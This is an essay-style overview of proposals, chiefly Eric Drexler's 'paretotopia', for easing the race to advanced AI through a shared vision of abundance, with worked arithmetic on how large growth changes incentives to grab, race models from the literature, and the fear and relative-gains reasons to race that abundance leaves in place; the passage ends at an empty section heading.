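# Shared visions of abundance as a way to ease the race to advanced AI

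## What a shared picture of abundance is meant to do

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a shared vision of abundance is a description of a future of great plenty that rival parties each say they want. Some writers propose that governments and companies competing to build the most capable AI would take fewer risks if they first agreed on such a future. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest case for this. He calls the futures he envisions "paretotopia".

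The proposal responds to mutual fear. The Chinese and US governments both treat leadership in AI as a strategic imperative, according to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, and the leading companies in both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the conventional wisdom that an AI arms race will define the century and that one side could win it as early as 2030. A government that believes this sees both falling behind and slowing down to be careful as intolerable.

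A 2023 essay in TIME compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, he would sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might be about to go. Everyone already knows about the riches, but this doesn't slow anyone down, because no one has a reason to think Bob will walk. A shared vision of abundance therefore has to give each person a reason to expect the others to walk, as well as describe the riches.

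### The terms

The transition is the period in which AI goes from today's systems to ones that can do nearly all human work, and it could be short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months, with material abundance among the possible gains. Abundance here means a large increase in productive capacity. Drexler's usual example is a thousandfold increase.

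The interim is the part of the transition before that abundance arrives, while power over AI is still contested. Specialists disagree about how dangerous it is compared with the competition around it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND and Perry World House, 2025) addresses whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race towards it.

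A race is a competition to reach advanced AI first in which each party gives up safety or restraint for speed. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of the conquest of a peaceful competitor. If that is right, the interim has no natural end, because a country that reaches some level of AI first still faces a rival that is close behind and now more frightened.

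The "Pareto" in paretotopia comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-preferred when at least one party is better off and none is worse off. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, keeps that strict definition for single outcomes and relaxes it for whole futures. Paretotopian outcomes are accessible futures that a wide range of actors today would strongly prefer, in which almost everyone is better off than in the current state and almost no one is worse off. Under the strict test, a single loser, however small the loss, could disqualify a future that everybody else wanted. Adding "almost" avoids this problem but leaves open who the exceptions are.

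The definition compares paretotopia only with the present. A government that expects to win the race might agree that paretotopia is better than today and still prefer victory. Drexler responds that when the total grows a thousandfold, the extra value of a lopsided share becomes small compared with the risk of fighting for it. The definition also leaves out the transition from the present to the future state. In the last footnote of the 2024 article, Drexler grants that his argument does not address the "deep disruptions of human affairs" that he expects in any scenario of great technological capability.

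### Realistic, credible, plausible

Drexler (2018) set out the strategy in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He began by distinguishing "realistic" technologies, which physics and engineering allow, from "credible" ones, which serious people in government can discuss as real possibilities. In his view the two sets did not overlap at all, which makes it hard to plan for the future, let alone align rivals around it.

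He proposed bridging the gap with a middle set of technologies he called "plausible", which are milder versions of the realistic ones and are unfamiliar but not exotic. An official who finds the idea of harnessing a star's output absurd can still discuss very cheap solar panels. In the talk, he paired the realistic and plausible technologies roughly like this.

| Realistic, on Drexler's view of the physics | Milder version open to discussion |
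|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Extensive use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Strong, scalable automation, already a worry because of jobs |
| Energy on the scale of the solar system, about 10²⁶ watts | Very inexpensive solar power, with enough to spare for capturing carbon |
| Material resources on the scale of the solar system | Asteroid mining and more efficient use of resources |
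| Absolute defensive stability (defences so good that attack is pointless) | Greater defensive stability |

The substitution works only if the mild version leads planners to the same policies as the strong one. Drexler wanted plausible technologies that bring the same kinds of opportunity and risk, and therefore call for the same kinds of policy. The ones in the table may not qualify. Earlier in the same talk, he pointed out that rivals still have plenty to fight over after a 50 per cent expansion, because if one party grabs 90 per cent of the new total, the other is worse off than before. The pressure eases only when the expansion is enormous. Most listeners probably associate cheap solar power and automated factories with an expansion closer to 50 per cent than to a thousandfold. An official could therefore accept every entry in the right-hand column and still conclude that shares are worth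 fighting over. Drexler claimed only that the milder picture, in which resources need not limit growth in the near term, is enough to loosen "some of the zero-sum mentality", the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Another question is who decides what is realistic. Drexler's test case is atomically precise fabrication, which means making goods with control over where each atom goes. He says that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles in 2006 and called for a research programme, but that political opposition then buried the report. If he is right, a technology can be sound and still be left out of serious discussion for twenty years. The same history also gives a sceptical official reason to be cautious about the left-hand column, because endorsing a technology's principles does little to show when anyone will build it.

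### From track two to the hard shove

Once there are plausible versions, experts would discuss the subject in track two talks, which are unofficial talks among specialists and advisers that prepare options for governments. (Track one means official talks, though Drexler also uses the phrase for business as usual.) Drexler wants the experts to draft policies that seem acceptable to the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires, and that also make the rural poor well off. The drafters should understand each group's concerns in that group's own terms.

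Officials don't have to believe any of it at this stage. Drexler imagined them politely replying that they are of course focused on the real world, but if this crazy stuff happens, maybe they will take the advice. That would be a good result for his purposes, because the policies would then be part of contingency planning.

The next step is what Drexler called a "hard shove" from reality. AI visibly begins to transform production, which discredits existing policies and the assumptions behind them. Fighting over resources in the South China Sea, to use his example, starts to look absurd. Leaders ask what to do instead and find draft agreements ready. Drexler added an important condition, which is that many institutions must hold the same picture and everyone must know that everyone else knows it. If each government kept its plan private, they would all still have to guess what the others were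 thinking.

Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, turned the idea into a four-stage scenario. First, track-two dialogues and studies of AI-enabled defences lay the groundwork, drawing on lessons from US–Soviet arms control. Second, mounting uncertainty forces a strategic reassessment, and the contingency plans become the new consensus. Third, governments verify one another's steps and shift their military forces together, which they can do quickly because AI does much of the design and production. Fourth, the great powers reach a stable balance in which they keep their autonomy and their remaining quarrels no longer threaten anyone's existence. He suggests that officials might find a shift in military forces over years credible, while months might be realistic. Preparing for the slower shift would include most of the preparation needed for the faster one.

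In the 2018 talk, the prospect of sudden abundance discredits the old policies. In the 2024 scenario, most of the pressure for change comes from danger. No competitor can predict the pace of AI, the weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides, so leaders start looking for a way out. Abundance mainly makes that way out attractive.

This raises a difficulty about timing. In a footnote, Drexler allows that a power confident of winning an arms race might have reason to commit to it, but he answers that technical uncertainty rules out such confidence "until late in the game", if it ever comes. Yet he also expects the pivot to cooperation to come late, so one power could first think it can win just when he expects leaders to turn to the prepared agreements. He notes that an adversary might see that confidence as an existential threat and strike first. The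 strategy therefore depends on a period when the old policies already look hopeless but nobody yet feels sure of victory. Drexler has reasons for expecting the uncertainty to last, but he does not show that there will be such a period, or that it will be long enough to use.

### A claim about perceived interests

In the 2024 article on goal alignment, Drexler says that AI-enabled capabilities could reshape incentives, provided that people understand the prospects and their implications in advance. He describes the mechanism this way: "Changes in perceived options can change perceived interests". His claim is narrower than the old hope that prosperity brings peace, because abundance that arrives as a surprise, after the fighting has started, would not have the effect he describes.

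Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, shows how this is supposed to work between two great powers. Each can cooperate, by seeking defences that protect both, or try to dominate. Both would benefit from cooperating, but officials rule this out because they think reliable defences are technically infeasible. Neither side will accept subordination, which rules out the two outcomes in which one side dominates the other. That leaves both sides competing, although both would prefer to cooperate. A better understanding of what is technically possible makes cooperation an option again without changing the payoffs.

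This reasoning is sound provided that the deleted option really is feasible, and the argument depends mostly on that. Drexler names three obstacles to the shift: gaps in knowledge, the inertia of institutions organized around winning, and the fear that an adversary will exploit any move towards cooperation. A well-drawn picture of the future helps with the first. It may help a little with the second if it gives defence ministries and contractors a role they would like. It does very little about the third, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. He proposes that a state that sees the better option should put pressure on one that doesn't, mainly by warning of the dangers both already face.

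Drexler is blunter in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis from about January 2026: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Abundance weakens the incentive to gamble and creates room for cooperation, but getting out of the arms race also takes confidence that defences will hold and verification that the other side is not preparing to strike. The rest of the sequence is the same as in 2018. Official policy stays competitive while analysts develop alternatives that their superiors need not endorse. When the consensus breaks down, decision-makers can use those alternatives even though they never commissioned them.

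None of this is a forecast. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler explains that he reasons backward from success. He assumes that people will be able to steer superintelligent AI, because he thinks nothing else matters if they can't, and then asks what else a good outcome would need. One of those needs is recognizing the prospect of abundance. Reasoning backward is a reasonable way to find options, but it can't show how far a government should rely on any of them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, calls the approach "strategic judo", which means shaping circumstances so that the powerful push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also lists questions Drexler says little about, including where the path branches, which actions would have leverage at those branches, and how far economic power will concentrate along the way.

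### Paretotropism

Paretotopia is a destination. Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller use a related word, "paretotropism", for movement towards the very large improvements in which everybody gains, without a commitment to any one final state. The ending is the same as in "phototropism", the turning of a plant towards light.

The case for the variant starts from disagreement about values. At the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, the economist Robin Hanson spoke on how values change over time (Hanson, in *Value Drift & Paretotropism*), and Miller followed him on voluntary cooperation. The session's premise was that values differ widely, even within one person, and drift as circumstances change. If so, a detailed blueprint is a poor thing to agree on, because people already want different things and what they want will change. Voluntary exchange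 doesn't need a blueprint, because two parties who accept a deal each expect to gain by their own standards, and they can keep trading without agreeing on what the world should finally look like. Miller's book with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson relies on technologies for this kind of cooperation, including secure commerce without a central authority, to open what the Foresight Institute calls "Paretotropian futures" in its *Gaming the Future Book Club* announcement.

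It is easier to get rivals to sign a vision that sets a direction, and each step gives them something to check. But this approach has two drawbacks. First, some large improvements require a period when things get worse for somebody, and a rule that every step must leave everyone better off would prevent them. Second, it conflicts with Drexler's own argument that abundance weakens the motive for greed only when decision-makers face what is in effect one decision about one huge expansion. He warns that a series of small decisions is different. If the expansion is divided into modest steps, the gains at each step are modest too, so relative shares matter about as much as they do today. Yet he also says, in *Coercive Cooperation*, that realistic paths out of an arms race "must be incremental". Leaders would somehow have to take small steps while keeping the whole expansion in view.

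### Two questions to carry forward

It is hard to tell whether a shared vision has changed anyone's conduct, because Drexler's strategy permits rivals to go on competing until late in the transition. He thinks it unrealistic to propose reversing current trends, and in the synthesis he says that even a continuing military build-up can serve the eventual pivot. A government that sincerely holds the vision and is waiting to act on it may therefore behave, for years, just like one that has endorsed the vision and forgotten it. Observers cannot tell the two apart by their statements, but they might by steps that a government would take only if its aims or expectations had changed, such as letting in inspectors or giving up a lead.

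A shared picture of abundance may leave out a dispute over who controls AI in the interim. Two governments can sincerely want the same abundance while each insists on controlling the decisive systems until it arrives. So can two companies, or a company and the public. A description of the future that all of them would endorse may omit their disagreement, because they disagree about how to get there.

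## Calculating how abundance changes the reward for taking more

Drexler's argument that abundance reduces rivalry rests on a small example, which he presents mostly in diagrams. Two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. Then the stock grows, and they have to decide how to divide the larger amount. The numbers below are not his, but they follow from his set-up by simple arithmetic. They support his conclusion only under some conditions, which anyone drafting a vision of abundance needs to know.

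### An equal split against a 90 per cent grab

Each party starts with half of one unit. Drexler measures the value a party places on its holdings by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party's gain is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new holdings to its old ones.

If the total grows to 1.5 units, an equal split gives each party 0.75, a gain of 0.41, while a party that takes 90 per cent gets 1.35, a gain of 0.99. If the total grows to 1,000 units, an equal split gives each party 500, a gain of 6.91, while a party that takes 90 per cent gets 900, a gain of 7.50.

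The extra from grabbing is 0.59 in both cases because it is the logarithm of 0.9/0.5, which depends only on the two shares. On this measure, abundance leaves the reward for greed unchanged but makes it smaller relative to the gain from sharing. The extra is larger than the gain from sharing when growth is modest, but less than a tenth of it when growth is thousandfold.

The comparison matters because a grab can fail. Suppose a failed grab starts a fight that wipes out the growth and returns both parties to 0.5, a gain of zero. Grabbing is then worth the trouble only if

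chance of failure < 1 − (gain from an equal split ÷ gain from a grab).

A party would accept up to a 59 per cent chance of failure with a total of 1.5, but only about 8 per cent with a total of 1,000. The table adds two intermediate totals and two other ways of valuing resources.

| Total grows to | Gain from equal split (log) | Gain from 90% grab (log) | Risk worth running: logarithmic value | Risk worth running: every unit worth the same | Risk worth running: value falls off faster |
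|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% | 71% | 54% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% | 47% | 12% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 5.19 | 11% | 45% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% | 44% | 1% |

Most of the fall in tolerable risk comes from the first tenfold growth, which cuts it from 59 to 20 per cent on the logarithmic measure. A further hundredfold growth only brings it down to 8 per cent. A drafter whose audience finds a thousandfold expansion absurd can therefore describe a tenfold one and keep most of the reduction. But the description does have to suggest tenfold growth, because officials who imagine growth of 50 per cent are still in the first row of the table.

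The right-hand columns show how much the results depend on the shape of the curve. Economists describe that shape with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 when every unit is worth the same and 1 for the logarithm. The extra from grabbing grows with the total when the index is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so the logarithm is the borderline case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people usually have an index above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. The last column uses 1.4. At that value, the extra from grabbing is about 13 times smaller with thousandfold growth than with 50 per cent growth, and almost no gamble is worth taking.

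The evidence about ordinary people therefore supports Drexler's conclusion more strongly than his own logarithm does. It is less clear whether that evidence applies to governments and companies. The index describes how people treat gambles with their own wealth, and a defence ministry that wants a larger arsenal than its rival, or a company that wants the whole market, may not behave like a household deciding whether to buy insurance.

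Drexler makes a similar point in a footnote. For someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption, the logarithm values getting $200,000 instead of $100,000 as much as getting $200 million instead of $100 million, yet most people would care far more about the first difference. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on a person's position when judging it, and that no single formula works across such a range of wealth. A curve with an index above 1 would also produce this preference, even if value didn't depend on the person's position when judging. On either explanation, his argument relies on leaders judging the coming division of wealth from today's position, because doubling may tempt them again once they have grown used to being rich.

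### What a failed grab leaves behind

The 8 per cent figure assumes that a fight destroys the abundance. If the growth instead survives the fight, and a failed grabber ends up with 10 per cent while its rival takes 90, the tolerable risk on the logarithmic measure is 27 per cent whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Growth makes no difference because the payoffs from winning and losing both scale up with the total. The same is true for any other constant index, although the percentage differs from one index to another.

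This is a serious gap, because many rivalries in AI look more like the second case than the first. If one company loses the race to another, the winner still builds the technology and the economy still grows. Under the logarithmic argument, a company that expects this has no reason to become more careful when told that the prize is a thousand times larger. War between nuclear powers is different again. A country that would lose 99 per cent of what it has today in a failed grab would tolerate only about a 10 per cent risk even with modest growth. Abundance lowers that to about 5 per cent, so most of the restraint comes from fear of the war.

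The other party's outcome changes more. After 50 per cent growth, a 90 per cent grab leaves it with 0.15 units, less than a third of its starting 0.5. After thousandfold growth, the same grab leaves it far better off than before, as Drexler pointed out, because its 10 per cent is 100 units, two hundred times what it started with.

This is good news in material terms, as Drexler says, but it also weakens the other party's reason to resist. Offered 10 per cent of 1,000 units, that party can accept a gain of 5.30, or fight for an equal split worth 6.91 and risk gaining nothing. On resources alone, it should fight only if its chance of success is above 77 per cent. With a total of 1.5 units, it would fight at any odds, because accepting 10 per cent means losing most of what it has. A party planning to take the larger share of an abundant total could do the same calculation and conclude that nobody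 will stop it. Drexler argues that attempts at large unilateral gains invite opposition. They probably do, but the opposition has to come from something his resource calculation omits, such as resentment at an unfair division or fear of what the richer party will do next.

### One decision or seventeen

The arithmetic also shows why Drexler's argument works only if leaders treat the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is about 17 successive increases of 50 per cent. For a leader who looks only at the next increase, the first row of the table applies every time, with a tolerable risk of 59 per cent. The rivals would then have to resist the temptation to take more at each of the 17 steps.

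How much growth leaders plan for depends partly on how fast it comes. Drexler puts past global growth at around 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a 50 per cent increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes about two centuries, so no leader has ever had to make decisions about a thousandfold increase. If AI compresses that increase into a decade, it falls within an ordinary planning horizon.

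A far-sighted leader could treat even a gradual expansion as one decision if a failed grab at the first step would forfeit all the later ones. The leader would then have the whole thousandfold gain to lose and should accept only the 8 per cent risk. But this restraint weakens as growth arrives and less of it remains to be lost. The tolerable risk is 22 per cent with five steps to go, and it is back to 59 per cent at the last step. Being rich by then does not make the leader more cautious, because only proportional gains and losses count on this measure. An agreement that relies on the prospect of abundance therefore needs other support near the end, such as defences and inspections that the parties set up while that prospect still restrained them.

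It can also be hard to recognise when the time for a decision has come. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. It proposes that decision-makers agree in advance on a clear trigger, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. The trigger is mainly meant to get governments to prepare in time. It could also replace a series of small choices with one large one, if rivals agreed to negotiate the whole division of gains once it was reached.

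### A sure share or a chance at everything

In the same 2025 paper, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill imagine the United States and China each promising that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should want this because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Likewise, they think a country in the lead should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent to an 80 per cent chance of everything and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

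In each pair the average amount is the same, so the preference for certainty comes from diminishing returns. The preference is strong in Drexler's example, where the total grows to 1,000 and a loser stays at today's 0.5. On the logarithmic measure, a sure 20 per cent is then worth about as much as a 79 per cent chance of everything. A front-runner offered a sure 80 per cent should refuse only if it is more than 97 per cent confident of winning everything. With a total of 1.5, that threshold would be about 80 per cent. Abundance helps here because a large share of a very large total is worth nearly as much as the whole.

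A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an argument that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. If cooperation gets the world safely to abundance, a party may receive more in absolute terms from a smaller share of the result than it could expect from competing. For example, a fifth of 1,000 units is 200, twice what the winner would get if rivals sabotaged each other and left a total of only 100. Even a party that values every unit equally should then cooperate. The argument is strong if racing would destroy most of the gains, but it doesn't apply if a race would end in the same abundance under one owner. In that case, the argument for sharing depends on parties wanting insurance against losing.

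*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, had already made the insurance case. It argues that nobody can yet be sure who will create advanced AI, or when or where. Since most actors value extra wealth less as they get richer, they should all want a scheme that redistributes some of the gains. The chapter applies the same reasoning to power, arguing that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

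The claim about power is the more doubtful of the two for a race between governments and companies. Bostrom and colleagues make it about typical individuals, but the people who run states and AI companies are not a random sample, and some have spent their careers giving up safety to gain influence. The insurance argument also weakens as the race goes on, because a party that can see it is winning has less need to insure against losing.

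Bostrom and colleagues have a second argument, which holds even if one party ends up with nearly everything. At some level of wealth, a state can transform other people's lives for such a small share of its income that it needs to care about them only slightly. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which takes about six doublings. In an economy a thousand times larger, the same income would cost less than half of one per cent of output. They say it is important that the share going to widely held but weakly supported values is not zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

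This is useful to someone drafting a vision, because a party may find it easy to promise a small fraction of an enormous total. They also argue that promising it to everyone is fair, because even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears some of the risk from building it and so should share in the benefit. A guaranteed minimum does less to calm a race, though, because the rivals could quickly agree on it and keep fighting over the other 99 per cent.

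### Enmity in a race for AI

A race is dangerous because a party can move faster by being less careful, which the examples so far leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its project succeeds, and if it fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

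A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity, written *e*, if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At 0.4, a rival's safe victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety follows from the temptation facing the runner-up. Call the gap between them Δ and the leader's safety *s*. To win, the runner-up has to drop its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays out as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

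*s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and still wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when capabilities vary at random. The next table applies it to a race in which capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability.

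| Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |

These results don't depend on the size of the prize. If abundance made a safe win and a rival's safe win each a thousand times more valuable, both sides of the runner-up's comparison would grow a thousandfold and its choice would stay the same. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and likewise find that multiplying winners' and losers' payoffs by the same factor doesn't change how anyone behaves. In their version, a pledge to give away part of the prize makes the race safer only by reducing the effective enmity. A shared vision would also have to reduce the effective enmity to make the race safer.

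Drexler's example shows that abundance lowers the danger only if losers expect to get some of it. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Suppose the winner takes 90 per cent of 1,000 units, the loser gets 10 per cent and a disaster returns both to 0.5. On the logarithmic measure, enmity is 0.29 and the two-team risk is about 26 per cent. If the loser gets nothing beyond the 0.5 it already has, enmity is 1 and the risk is 67 per cent, however large the total. A disaster that left both parties far worse off than today would lower enmity in each case. A vision of a thousandfold expansion that doesn't specify who gets what may therefore leave enmity unchanged.

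*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries with the same pair of payoffs, 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, but calls *W* the size of the winner's advantage. That is a better description than "enmity", which can mislead by suggesting hatred that goodwill might cure. Even friendly governments would have a high *W* if the winner could dictate terms to the loser. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A shared vision by itself provides only common aims, and it changes the payoffs only if each party believes that a winning rival would act on them.

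The party that is behind probably most needs to believe this, so a vision that reassures only the leader is not enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. In each round of the experiment, two players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, while the payoffs in a single round never exceeded 2.4. Since the loser got none of the 100 units, the game resembled a race with high enmity.

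In their model, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, in the same kind of race as in the table, this ignorance cuts the risk from 42 per cent to zero. Talks to draft a shared vision could lower enmity by revealing each side's aims, but could undo some of the benefit if they also revealed who was ahead. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, points the other way. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a measured pace. The results probably differ because the first race is run once and the second goes on for years. Knowing that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners in a single race, but in a long one a firm that holds back needs to see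 that the other is holding back too.

### Wants that abundance can and cannot fill

All these calculations assume that the parties want resources, but the results depend heavily on what they want them for. Some wants are satiable, meaning that beyond a certain point more brings no benefit. If a country wanted only to meet its people's needs for food, medicine and housing, and 100 units were enough, an equal split of 1,000 would give it five times what it needed. A grab would add nothing, so it wouldn't be worth any risk of failure. Drexler lists satiable desires among the factors that help his case, along with goods such as information that one person can use without leaving less for others.

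Other wants have no upper limit. A government or founder who wants to settle as many star systems as possible, or to create as many flourishing lives as possible, may value the thousandth unit as much as the first. A party that does belongs in the column of the first table where every unit is worth the same, and it would accept a 44 per cent chance of failure however large the expansion became. Such aims sound eccentric today because nobody can act on them, but abundance would make them practical.

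Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect more of this kind of disagreement as wealth grows. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are good, largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has as much of them as they can use, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they differ. In Forethought's example, some people think a good life aims at pleasure, and others think it aims at satisfying preferences. Both groups favour curing diseases, but with enough technology, the life that each considers best might look worthless to the other. A vision built around cures and cheap energy may therefore win wide agreement by leaving out the later choices that would divide people.

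Positional goods are harder still, because their value lies in having more than others, and no expansion can give two countries first place. Drexler concedes that concern for status limits how far abundance can align goals, but he thinks great wealth eases the problem because everyone can live well even when fortunes are very unequal. In the talk, he imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft.

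That works for parties who want to keep their rank but not for those who want to improve it. Suppose a party cares equally about its holdings and their ratio to its rival's, and values both logarithmically. With 50 per cent growth, it would accept an 87 per cent chance of failure to grab 90 per cent of the total. With thousandfold growth, it would accept a 29 per cent chance. Abundance still helps, but that risk is nearly four times what a party that cares only about resources would tolerate. A party that cared only about the ratio would gain nothing from an equal split, and it would gamble at any odds as long as failure only returned it to parity.

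Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others "remains problematic", and he connects it with security, because those who are outmatched also fear being shut out or attacked. His test for a good future does not rule out such power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how the first country or company to claim the resources of space could come to dominate everyone else without fighting them or making them poorer in absolute terms. Almost everyone could be better off than today in such a future, so it could count as paretotopian, even though few of the countries that came second would consider it shared.

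### Whether leaders believe the forecast

The calculations also treat the expansion as certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that decision-makers might care less about their share of the total, and so be more willing to cooperate, if they knew what was coming, but that remarkably few of them have recognized the possibility. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far leaders now believe in the expansion, and those who are unsure of it will hold back less.

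Suppose a leader sees a 10 per cent chance of thousandfold growth and otherwise expects growth of 50 per cent. If a failed grab would again wipe out all the growth, the tolerable risk on the logarithmic measure is 36 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent if the leader gives the two outcomes even odds. Moving a sceptic from no belief to 10 per cent lowers the tolerable risk by almost half as much as full conviction would. This is encouraging for Drexler's plan to get officials to treat great abundance as a contingency, since the prospect can affect their decisions even if they don't expect it.

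But persuasion has to reach both sides, because a leader who still expects ordinary growth will keep accepting a 59 per cent risk. It also has to convince each leader both that the thousandfold expansion will happen and that they will get a share of it. A leader who believes only in the expansion will conclude that the race matters more than they had thought, and their enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues will still be close to 1.

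## Identifying the reasons to race that abundance leaves in place

A party that would be content with half of an abundant total may still race, because a rival that wins could leave it with nothing. Drexler's arithmetic concerns greed, the wish to take more than an agreed share. But fear of ending up at the mercy of a rival that took more can drive a race even between parties who have no greed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it will build superintelligence, although it would rather nobody did.

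Greed can be measured by what a party gains from racing when its rival holds back, and fear by what it gains from racing when its rival also races. Three payoff tables from the debate over AI can be read this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the table that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, with 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. Drexler gives 95 each for cooperation, 100 for a party that dominates, and −100 for the party it dominates. He marks mutual competition "±100?", which averages zero if the odds are even. Katzke and Futerman give 10 each for restraint, 1 each for a race, and 2 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0.

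| Payoffs from | Gain from racing if the rival holds back (greed) | Gain from racing if the rival races (fear) |
|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, on the case for racing | +1 | +2 |
| Drexler | +5 | about +100 |
| Katzke and Futerman | −8 | +1 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the signs and the proportions within a row can be interpreted. In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, racing is better only if the rival also races, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

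Abundance mainly affects the greed column of Drexler's table. He gives greed a value of only 5 because he applies his argument that a lopsided share of a huge total adds little, though he admits in a footnote that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". Fear is twenty times as large in the table, and a description of plenty does not reduce it unless it also changes what happens to the loser.

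### When a rival's gains can become force

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states care about their own gains or about how those gains compare with others'. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that concern for relative gains can arise even among states that want only their own economic welfare. In his model, two states can cooperate economically, but either may later attack, and the one that gained more from cooperating is more likely to win a war. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, a state has to refuse deals that would enrich it but enrich its rival more. It can accept those deals if the losses would be too high for either state to consider war.

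Suppose two countries start with half a unit of wealth each and expect to divide 1,000 units 600 to 400. The second country would become 800 times richer. But if the first can use its extra 200 units to build weapons that the second cannot resist, it could take the second's 400. The second country then has a reason to race even if it doesn't care about rank for its own sake. It would gladly accept the same split if the first country couldn't turn its surplus into force.

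The question for AI is therefore how easily a country could use its lead to coerce others. One reason to think it would be easy is that, according to Katzke and Futerman, the military and civilian applications of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable, so a country can't develop one without the other. But they also argue that lasting military dominance would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. If it couldn't, they say, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the other countries could hold out together and catch up.

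Anyone drafting a vision of abundance faces a difficulty in promising a thousandfold expansion within a decade. The prospect weakens greed, but such an abrupt change would also let a small lead become an overwhelming one. An official who is convinced that the expansion is coming therefore has some reason to believe that a small lead would grow this way.

### Promises the stronger side could break

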